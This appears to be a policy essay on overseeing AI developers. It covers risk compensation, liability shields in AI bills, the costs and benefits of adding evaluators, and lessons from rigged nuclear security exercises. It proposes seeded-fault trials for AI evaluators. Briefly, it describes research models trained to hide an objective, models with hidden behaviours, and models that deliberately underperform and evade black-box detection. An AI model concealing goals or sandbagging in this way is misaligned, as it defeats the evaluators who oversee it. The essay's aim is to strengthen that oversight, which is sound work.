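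Total harm is the number of risky acts multiplied by the average harm from each. If a safeguard removes a share *s* of the harm from each act, total harm stays the same when the number of acts is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). For example, if a safeguard halves the harm from each act, doubling the number of acts cancels the benefit.

| Harm the safeguard removes from each act | Rise in risky acts that cancels it |
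|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

A smaller response cancels only part of the benefit. If a safeguard halves the harm from each risky act and people respond by committing such acts 30% more often, total harm still falls by 35%.

People who overrate a safeguard can do more damage than they would without it. Suppose a developer believes that outside testing halves the harm from each risky release, so it doubles the number of risky releases, expecting total harm to stay the same. If testing actually cuts the harm per release by only 20%, total harm rises by 60%.

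The same calculation applies to a second overseer. If it cuts misses from 20% to 4%, the developer would have to submit five times as many dangerous models for the same number to get through as with one overseer. With a beta factor of 0.3, the pair misses about 8%, so the developer would have to submit only about two and a half times as many.

A developer may cut its own testing once an outside evaluator is also checking for dangers. Suppose the developer originally misses 20% of dangers, the evaluator independently misses 20% of those it covers, and the developer acts on every warning. If the evaluator covers every danger, the two together miss fewer than the developer used to miss alone, unless the developer stops testing altogether. If the evaluator covers only half the dangers but the developer cuts testing for all of them, the two together miss more than the developer used to miss alone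 once the developer's own miss rate rises above one third.

### What happened when cars became safer

Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an early argument that better brakes alone will not make driving safer. Drivers soon learn that the car can stop in a shorter distance, and then leave only the same margin relative to that distance as before.

The economist Sam Peltzman looked for this effect in American accident figures, and *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) reports evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risk after safety rules came in. The first federal rules, in 1966, required seat belts and other devices. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. Comparing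 that estimate with the actual deaths showed no benefit from the rules. They seemed to have caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the finding differently, as fewer deaths among people in cars offset by more deaths among people outside them. This version is more worrying for AI because the added danger falls on people other than the protected driver.

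Later studies found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety devices, but that the benefit appeared to be far larger than the offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behavior.

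Peltzman now calls the original work "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He says his critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the response. He also says he never told anyone not to wear a seat belt.

The response does seem to have been large in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, safety changes did not change the number of driver casualties. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in how likely an accident was to kill them.

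When cars are made safer, racing drivers have an obvious reason to drive faster, because they may lose to rivals who do. Commuters would save only a few minutes. AI developers also compete, so they are more like racing drivers. But a crash hurts the driver, while a dangerous model mostly harms people outside the company. A test that protects those people gives the developer a reason to take more risk only if it was holding back for fear of harming them, or of the lawsuits and bad publicity that would follow.

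### Legal protection for certified developers

A seat belt makes a driver less afraid of a crash, but it also reduces the harm from one. Legal protection makes a developer less afraid of lawsuits without making its model any safer, so it does nothing to offset any extra risk it encourages. The testing behind a certificate may still remove some of the harm.

California considered such protection in a bill, SB 813. In the March 2025 version, private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model would have had a complete defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

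The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. Companies that used a certified model might even avoid looking, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. In the analysis's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but sends its cars out anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer.

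This was a prediction, and the bill's supporters had a reasonable argument too. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that companies would choose whether to seek certification and would have to meet a higher standard of care to get it. Legal protection could therefore attract developers that would otherwise refuse any outside check. Offering it would be worthwhile if the checks prevented more harm than the protection encouraged.

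The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, replied that a developer can already argue in court that meeting a good standard shows it took proper care. The extra protection would matter most when the standard was poor. The objection is strong, but a developer might still value knowing in advance how a court would treat its certificate.

Even partial protection from liability can change whether a developer takes a precaution. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would save $5 million on average by taking the precaution. If a certificate means that injured people win only 30% of the time, the developer saves $1.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The precaution would still be worth buying if they won 80% of the time, because it would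 save $4 million.

Several American bills have offered protection of different strengths:

| Bill | What the developer must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Have the model certified | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, after amendments agreed in April 2025 | The same | A presumption that it took due care, which evidence can overturn |
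| California SB 813, as enacted in September 2026 | Nothing; audits are optional | A court can consider an audit |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety documents and follow its safety protocol | No liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly |
| Ohio HB 628 | Have the system verified by a licensed body | A presumption against liability |
| Federal RISE Act of 2025 | Disclose how the product works and was tested | Conditional immunity for the product's errors |

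California's legislators dropped the legal shield before the bill became law. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already treat audits in much the same way.

The Illinois bill required the least from developers in return for a liability shield. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could qualify without a certificate by publishing a report on the model and publishing and following its own safety protocol. OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic supported a rival one, and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass. The Ohio bill went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. The RISE Act concerns AI used by professionals, and VentureBeat describes the idea behind it as "transparency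 as the price of limited liability".

OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield fits the worry that developers will treat safety paperwork as legal protection. But Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also supported SB 813 and its companion law in September, when the shield was gone. That support committed OpenAI to little, because SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. Better evidence against that worry is that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the separate Illinois bill that made yearly audits compulsory, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

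### Signs in testing, releases and government use

There is less evidence about the other ways a developer might overcompensate. Anthropic dropped some automated tests of AI research ability for Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR also tested that ability, but Anthropic said it dropped them because models had become too capable for them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, so having outside evaluators had not made those tests a formality.

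It is also hard to tell whether outside testing speeds up releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after SecureBio delivered its final report. The company may have waited for the report, or it may have released the model sooner because SecureBio had tested it. But SecureBio's warning led OpenAI to repair the model before releasing it. The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 also delayed that model's general release, by at least 12 days if the reported dates are right.

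Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further, arguing that the government should block or reverse releases that don't meet high safety standards. A developer that wanted outside checks only as an excuse to move faster would be unlikely to ask for this, but the proposal isn't evidence of how Anthropic times its own releases.

Delays also don't rule out overcompensation. Suppose a developer without outside testers would release 10 risky models. With testers, it tries to release 16, and the testers stop four. The public sees four blocked releases and concludes that the testing works, although the developer released 12 risky models instead of 10.

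Governments can also overcompensate by permitting a use of AI because a review exists. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that California was rapidly expanding its use of AI as it passed the audit laws, and that its agencies had gained access to Anthropic's Claude. Those decisions can't have relied on a verification body approved under SB 813, because the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving one.

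The risk will be greater once certificates exist. The Senate committee expected a certificate to win the trust of government buyers. But the audits defined in SB 813 examine a company's controls for complying with state law, a much narrower question than whether a model is safe for a particular job. The law requires the state to announce that publishing its criteria doesn't endorse any AI system. A legislator could later check whether agencies heeded this notice by looking for purchases in which they relied on an audit instead of their own assessment.

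Overcompensation is not inevitable. An article from CSIS on nuclear policy, where rivals may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, argues that planners can limit or avoid the problem if they consider decision-makers' incentives, capabilities and knowledge. For AI, a legislature could leave developers liable for harm and require each certificate to list what the auditor did not examine, so that fewer people overrate the certificate.

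### What comparison could show the effect

To prove overcompensation, we would need to know what the developer would have done without the safeguard. Researchers who study drivers have the same problem, as Maheshri and Winston (2026) explain in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Most studies use police reports, which exist only for crashes, so they leave out the trips on which a safeguard or a careful driver prevented one. Drivers who choose safer cars may also already differ from other drivers. Simulators remove the physical and financial danger that shapes real driving, and people who agree to have cameras in their cars may drive better because someone is watching.

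Like police reports, AI incident reports are incomplete, because they leave out the models a developer repaired or abandoned. Developers that invite outside evaluators may already be more careful than others, which could hide any extra risk they take afterwards. A planning exercise with no revenue at stake would be weak evidence of how developers would handle a real release.

Maheshri and Winston think combined figures for many drivers can sometimes give a credible answer, when a rule affects some places or periods and not others for reasons unrelated to how people drive. There are too few leading AI developers to copy this method directly, but researchers could compare a developer's testing hours on shared and unshared subjects, as they could for an evaluator suspected of shirking. The unshared subject also shows the trend in testing hours. If a developer's hacking tests grow from 400 hours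 to 440 while its biology tests fall from 400 to 300 after an outsider takes up biology, the developer has cut biology testing by about 140 hours relative to that trend, or by less if it moved staff to hacking.

A lottery would provide more convincing evidence. An institute with enough staff to test half of the subjects could pick that half at random for each model and tell the developer which subjects it had picked before the developer planned its own tests and safeguards. If developers repeatedly planned less for the chosen subjects, the most likely reason would be that they expected the institute to test them. To learn whether that made the models more dangerous, researchers would also have to compare how many faults remained in the chosen and unchosen subjects after the developer and the institute had finished testing.

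A lottery among subjects couldn't show whether outside testing leads to earlier releases, because every subject shares the model's release date. To find out, a developer could record its planned release date and its safety conditions for release before it knew whether the institute would test the model. It would be good evidence of overcompensation if the developer repeatedly moved its release date up or loosened its conditions after learning that the institute would test. But a developer that knew researchers would read the record might behave better than usual.

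## Decide whether to add, merge or reassign overseers

A new overseer can catch dangers that the others miss. It can also make the others relax, share their blind spots, cause accidents or encourage developers to take more risk. Anyone deciding whether to add one has to weigh these effects together, and a simple formula helps:

expected harm per submitted model = *D* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ] + *n* × *a*

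Here *D* is the share of submitted models that are dangerous, and *n* is the number of overseers. The chance that a single fault hides a dangerous model from every overseer is *c*. If no such fault hides it, each overseer has a chance *m* of missing it. Each overseer also has a chance *a* of causing an accident of its own, such as leaking the model. The formula assumes that any one overseer can block a release and that an accident is as harmful as releasing a dangerous model.

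The inputs below are invented for illustration. Suppose *D* is 10%, *c* is 5% and *a* is 0.1%. An overseer working alone misses 20% of the dangerous models that the shared fault doesn't hide. Each overseer misses 30% of them when there are two overseers, 40% when there are three, and 50% when there are four.

| Overseers | Dangerous models released, per 10,000 submissions | Accidents caused by overseers | Total harm |
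|---|---|---|---|
| One | 240 | 10 | 250 (2.5%) |
| Two | 136 | 20 | 156 (1.6%) |
| Three | 111 | 30 | 141 (1.4%) |
| Four | 109 | 40 | 149 (1.5%) |

The third overseer prevents about 25 dangerous releases and causes 10 accidents, so it helps slightly. The fourth also causes 10 accidents but prevents only one or two dangerous releases.

Even the gain from the third overseer depends on developers behaving as they did before. If adding it led them to attempt riskier models, and *D* rose above about 11.3%, total harm would be higher than with two overseers.

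### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the third overseer stopped helping.

| Input | In the example | Third overseer stops helping at |
|---|---|---|
| Each overseer's misses when three check | 40% | 43% |
| Dangerous share once the third arrives, if it was 10% before | 10% | 11.3% |
| Accident risk per overseer | 0.1% | 0.25% |
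| Dangerous share, however many overseers there are | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a fault that defeats all | 5% | 62% |

The decision is most sensitive to how much the overseers relax. Few managers could tell whether their staff were missing 40% or 43% of dangers, yet that difference determines whether the third overseer is worth having.

The shared fault hardly affects whether to add an overseer, but it accounts for 50 of the dangerous releases in every row of the first table. Halving it would cut the total with two overseers from 156 to 133, which is better than adding a third overseer. Keeping both overseers as careful as they would be alone would do even more, cutting the total to 108.

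Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, reach a similar conclusion about engineered systems. They calculate how much redundancy remains worthwhile as shared causes of failure become more common, and how the cost of each extra unit changes that amount. They call unqualified criticism of redundancy "misguided" and would rather engineers work on the shared causes.

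The formula doesn't count safe models that are wrongly blocked. If each overseer independently blocked 10% of safe models, adding a third would block about 730 more safe models per 10,000 submissions and reduce total harm by the equivalent of about 15 dangerous releases. The third overseer would be worth adding only if a dangerous release did at least 50 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

Even the number of overseers can be hard to establish. Brundage and colleagues write that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them. A legislator should therefore ask the developer for a full list, in confidence if necessary. To look for shared faults, the legislator could map who pays, hosts and can instruct each party, then check the map against contracts and payment records, a step borrowed from the audit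 procedure that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. Two evaluators that depend on the same funder or the same computers may be less separate than they appear.

### A simulation of Sagan's guards

The formula compares fixed arrangements, whereas managers keep reacting to what they see. Ghaffarzadegan simulated this for a site that needs the equivalent of 10 fully effective guards and starts with eight. Managers hire whenever security seems too low, but hiring takes about three months and their impression of security is about six months behind. The site reaches its target when there are no side effects. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's three mechanisms, separately and in combination.

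Infiltrators among the guards, a form of common-mode error, made hiring more guards backfire, whereas shirking alone only made the site inefficient. The model assumes that guards are 70% effective when there are 1.2 times as many as the site needs, 60% at 1.5 times, and 55% at twice as many or more. At a site that needs 10 guards, 12 therefore do the work of only 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of 10.

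So hiring eventually succeeds, at a high price, but only because effectiveness never falls below 55%. If it could fall to zero, as in Sagan's own example, no amount of hiring might be enough. When Ghaffarzadegan combined shirking with infiltration, security fell further than with infiltration alone, because managers hired more guards to make up for the lost effort, which gave infiltrators more chances to get in.

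Overcompensation by itself didn't backfire either. Managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities or used existing ones harder, but they also hired more guards, and cut back when security fell. Over a longer period, though, the site kept expanding until infiltration could defeat it. This took longer when the attackers were weaker, but it happened however weak they were at the start.

In the simulation, the remedy was to expand supervision and vetting along with the guard force. AI overseers may need something similar, because somebody has to vet each evaluator's testers and check its test environments. If adding a third overseer reduced the vetting and checking each one received enough to double every overseer's accident risk to 0.2%, total harm in the earlier example would be 171, worse than the 156 with two.

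The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's hypotheses under particular assumptions, and can't show how strong the effects are at a real site.

### Published doubts about Sagan's argument

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, concluded that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended a risk-informed approach. In general, that means estimating how likely each kind of attack is, how much harm it would do and what would stop it before deciding how many guards to hire. This is a good objection to using the formula once for all the dangers a model might pose, instead of separately for each. If 10% of models were dangerous because of hacking and 2% because of biology, the example's other figures would justify a third overseer for hacking but not for biology.

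Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, criticized Sagan for overstating the dangers of redundancy, and used the service record of airliner engines to distinguish two kinds of related failure. In a cascading failure, one unit's failure damages another, such as when an exploding engine wrecks the one next to it. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside the units, such as volcanic ash, disables them all.

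Similarly, each added overseer can bring new faults, but the weaknesses that overseers share exist however many there are, so the formula multiplies accident risk by *n* and leaves *c* unchanged. To decide where a danger belongs, a manager can ask whether it would exist without the new overseer. A leak from the new overseer's office counts toward accident risk because it couldn't happen without that overseer. A dangerous ability that nobody knows how to test for would exist anyway, so it belongs in *c* and is not a reason to avoid adding an overseer.

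The psychologist John Carroll defended redundancy less in his reply, *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004). According to Ghaffarzadegan, he argued that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes us feel safe. If he is right, the most important question about a new overseer may be what developers and officials would start to permit once it existed.

### Two ways across San Francisco Bay

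There is also evidence that duplication can help. *Redundancy in Public Transit* (Bendor, 1980) examines the San Francisco Bay Area, where a bus agency and a separate rail district ran overlapping services. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two organizations were almost completely independent, a failure at one didn't impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either part.

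The overlap proved useful again after the 1989 earthquake. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* credits the region's many parallel roads, bridges and transit systems with keeping people moving. Drivers who could no longer use the Bay Bridge could take other bridges, and many commuters switched to the rail tunnel under the bay. The tunnel was a good backup because it had a great deal of unused capacity. Similarly, an evaluator needs free staff to take over when another evaluator closes or loses its access.

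Bendor also studied Washington, D.C., where a single agency ran both buses and trains. He found it more reliable than expected, largely because of its conservative technical design, so a single organization can do well. But managers gave the ageing bus system too little support, and merging two overseers could leave part of their work similarly neglected.

The comparison with AI has limits. Passengers notice at once when a bus doesn't come and can take the train instead, but a missed danger in a model may stay hidden for years. Transit agencies also had little chance to slack off and rely on the others, because each had its own passengers to carry.

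### Choose between adding, merging and reassigning

Adding a third overseer with the same task is only one way to improve on a pair. The table applies the earlier inputs to some alternatives, again with invented miss rates.

| Change to two overseers that each miss 30% | Total harm per 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|
| None | 156 |
| Add a third with the same task, so that each misses 40% | 141 |
| Make the existing two more careful, so that each misses 25% | 129 |
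| Add a body that catches 80% of the dangers their shared fault hides | 126 |
| Merge them into one overseer that misses 15% | 203 |

**A body with a different task** makes sense when someone can name a danger that existing overseers don't test for, or a source of evidence they can't see. In this example, it would help as much as a third overseer with the ordinary task if it caught half of the dangers hidden by the shared fault. The two existing overseers are also less likely to relax, since the new body isn't doing their work. A new body is a poor choice if existing overseers miss dangers because they lack time or access, which a legislature could give them directly.

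**A merger** makes sense when several overseers run similar tests and none has enough staff for the hard ones. Blanken and Lepore describe similar duplication in the 1950s, when the US Air Force and Army separately developed the Thor and Jupiter missiles. A general said the missiles were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." Blanken and Lepore blame this duplication on services trying to expand. They contrast it with the American nuclear forces, where bombers, submarines and land-based missiles can all do the same job in very different ways.

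Merging two overseers is hard to justify, because the single overseer would need a miss rate of no more than about 10% to do as well as the pair. Merging is easier to justify when there are more overseers. Reducing four to three would help if each one's miss rate fell from 50% to just under 42%. After a merger, a separate budget for each subject would help prevent the neglect that Washington's buses suffered.

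**An accountable lead** fits when the overseers are capable but nobody is sure who should follow up a warning. A safety lead was part of the remedy that worked best for Srinivasan's teams of AI agents. For human overseers, the lead could keep a list of dangers and get a named person to accept each one. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have a named human sign every audit opinion, with the authority to withhold it. But the lead should not be able to overrule another overseer's warning, because approval would then depend on one body even if several had reviewed the model.

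**Separate findings** are a suitable change when overseers see one another's conclusions before forming their own. Each overseer would send its findings to a neutral office, which would release them only once everyone had reported. Cymek's experiments offer some support for this. An overseer that finds an immediate danger should still report it at once. The main drawback is delay, since one slow overseer could hold up a discussion that all of them need.

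Naming a lead and keeping findings separate are usually the easiest changes to try, because overseers can often adopt both by agreement and drop them if they fail. They would help as much as the third overseer in this example if they lowered each overseer's misses only slightly, from 30% to about 27%.

### What mock attacks on nuclear plants can teach

An arrangement can look sound and still fail, so it needs testing. American nuclear plants have tested their security since 1991 with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to hold one at each plant about every eight years.

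GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) examined reports on 80 of these exercises. Plants received up to 12 months' notice, and for at least 45 exercises they strengthened their defences beyond the normal security plan or gave guards extra training. Attackers won at least once in 22% of those 45 exercises, compared with 54% of the other 35.

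This comparison can't isolate the effect of guard numbers, which Bunn wanted evidence about, because plants had variously added guards, training, barriers and defensive positions. The groups may also be inaccurate. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises used more guards than the security plan required. If so, at least seven of the 35 apparently ordinary exercises had extra guards too.

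The figures do show how much preparation can inflate test results. Plants could also return to their usual defences afterwards, so the exercise revealed little about their security on an ordinary night. The Department of Energy, by contrast, which tests its own nuclear sites, made them keep any improvement they had introduced for an exercise.

The attackers were often a weak test as well. Plants chose them from their own managers and off-duty guards, who had no training in terrorist tactics, and some may have wanted the defenders to win.

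A June 2003 test at the Energy Department's Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee went wrong in another way. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the department's Office of Inspector General, reports that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before the test. It concludes that the results were "tainted".

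Current and former guards told the inspectors about other tricks going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would choose, and had swapped in their best guards. They also said some guards had covered the sensors that register laser hits with tape, mud or Vaseline. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and the two employees accused of leaking information denied it. The company that supplied the guards had also helped plan the tests.

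The Y-12 manager noticed the problem only because someone had predicted the result beforehand. The NRC caught a smaller case of cheating by changing the test. Its inspectors used to hold up cards with symbols along a plant's fence to check whether guards could read them on camera. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Security*, explains that plant staff learned the small set of symbols and shared them with the people watching the screens. The NRC secretly changed the cards and discovered the cheating when a guard reported seeing a symbol from the old set.

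Exercises have since improved. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the agency now tests each site every three years, controls the design of the exercises, and uses specially trained attackers whom it keeps separate from the plant's guards. Leaks are still hard to prevent. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that information about one planned mock attack was poorly protected, which may have helped the guards.

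Nuclear plants still get advance notice of security exercises, partly for safety. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* says that plants failed only one of 23 exercises in 2014, while airport screeners reportedly failed 95% of tests with mock explosives and banned weapons. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the airport tests were undercover. Testing an AI evaluator involves no armed people, so there is less reason to warn its staff.

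### A seeded-fault test for a third evaluator

Researchers already plant faults in AI models to test people who audit them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then examined the model. Three found it, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

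*AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviors, offers some practical lessons for designing a trial. A planted behavior is too easy to find if the model admits to it when asked. A trial also needs many different faults, because people can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In another experiment, black-box access, which lets people use a model but not see its internal workings, wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Because access affects what evaluators can find, a trial of whether they relax must give them the same time and access throughout.

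Suppose evaluators A and B already check models, and a government is considering adding C. An independent team could prepare 800 small review tasks that look like ordinary parts of the evaluators' work. Half would each contain one planted fault, such as a model that hides an ability or a developer's test log that comes from an older version than the one awaiting release. The hidden abilities should be harmless, such as skill at chess, so that a leak does no damage. The other half would have no faults, to measure false alarms. At an hour per task, A and B would each need 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks for one person.

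A and B check half of the tasks without C, and all three check the other half. A and B are told truthfully which arrangement applies. The arrangement should change by the month rather than by the task, because habits take time to form, and the months should be assigned at random.

Only the team that plants the faults knows where they are, and it should have no stake in how well the evaluators do. The heads of the three evaluators agree to the trial but don't see the list of planted faults. Their staff know that planted faults sometimes appear, just as airport screeners know that some of the threats they see are tests. One official outside the evaluators can check whether a planted fault caused an alarm before anyone warns the public or stops a release.

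With the miss rates used earlier, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Out of 200 planted faults in each arrangement | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both miss | 27 | 40 |
| C catches, of those | – | 18 |
| Nobody catches | 27 | 22 |

With C, the overseers would catch five more faults overall. C would find 18 that nobody else found, but A and B would miss 13 more than they did without C. A government that counted only C's finds would overestimate C's value more than threefold.

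The government should decide before the trial what result would count against adding C. With the accident risk and share of dangerous models assumed earlier, C has to reduce the number of faults that nobody catches by more than two in 200. A fall from 27 to 22 meets that standard but could easily be due to chance. To confirm a gain of that size, the trial would need about 2,800 faults in each arrangement.

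A trial of this size is better at exposing a bad addition. If 45 faults went uncaught with C present and 27 without it, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the government should not add C in that form. Catching only one or two of the 40 faults that A and B both missed would also count against C, because it would share most of their blind spots. A large rise in false alarms could be another reason to reject C. If the results are unclear, C's supporters should have to give some other reason for adding it, such as expertise that A and B lack.

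The nuclear exercises suggest some precautions. The team should write down its predictions and investigate surprisingly good scores as well as bad ones. Halfway through, it should replace some kinds of fault without telling anyone, and watch for testers who report a fault that is no longer there. A and B should not be able to bring in their best people just for the trial.

AI reviewers could run through thousands of faults, which would make small effects easier to detect. *AuditBench* notes that researchers have already replaced human teams with AI agents to make an auditing game repeatable. The results might not apply to people, so a government could use them to choose the most informative comparisons and then repeat those with human staff. Y-12 similarly simulated many attacks by computer and staged only some of them, because a live test there cost $50,000 to $85,000.

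### Test the response as well as the detection

A force-on-force exercise tests whether guards notice an intruder and whether they reach the intruder in time. Planted faults test only whether overseers notice a danger. A separate exercise could test the response.

An organizer might give one evaluator convincing evidence of a serious danger in a fictional model due for release the following morning, then time how long someone takes to stop the release. The developer's release managers and the relevant officials would take part without knowing the details. The organizer would run several rounds with two overseers and several with three, then compare the times. If two overseers usually get the release stopped within four hours, but three take ten because each waits to hear from the others, that counts against adding the third. Naming a lead might solve the problem, which the organizer could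 test by running the exercise again.

Somebody also has to act on the results. GAO found that when an NRC inspector caught a nuclear plant guard sleeping on duty for more than half an hour, the NRC classed it as a minor violation, partly because no attack had occurred in that time. The plant didn't have to reply in writing, inspectors didn't have to check that it had fixed the problem, and the NRC rated its security as meeting objectives. For AI evaluators, each missed fault should be assigned to a named person, who explains the miss and is tested on a new fault of the same kind a few months later.
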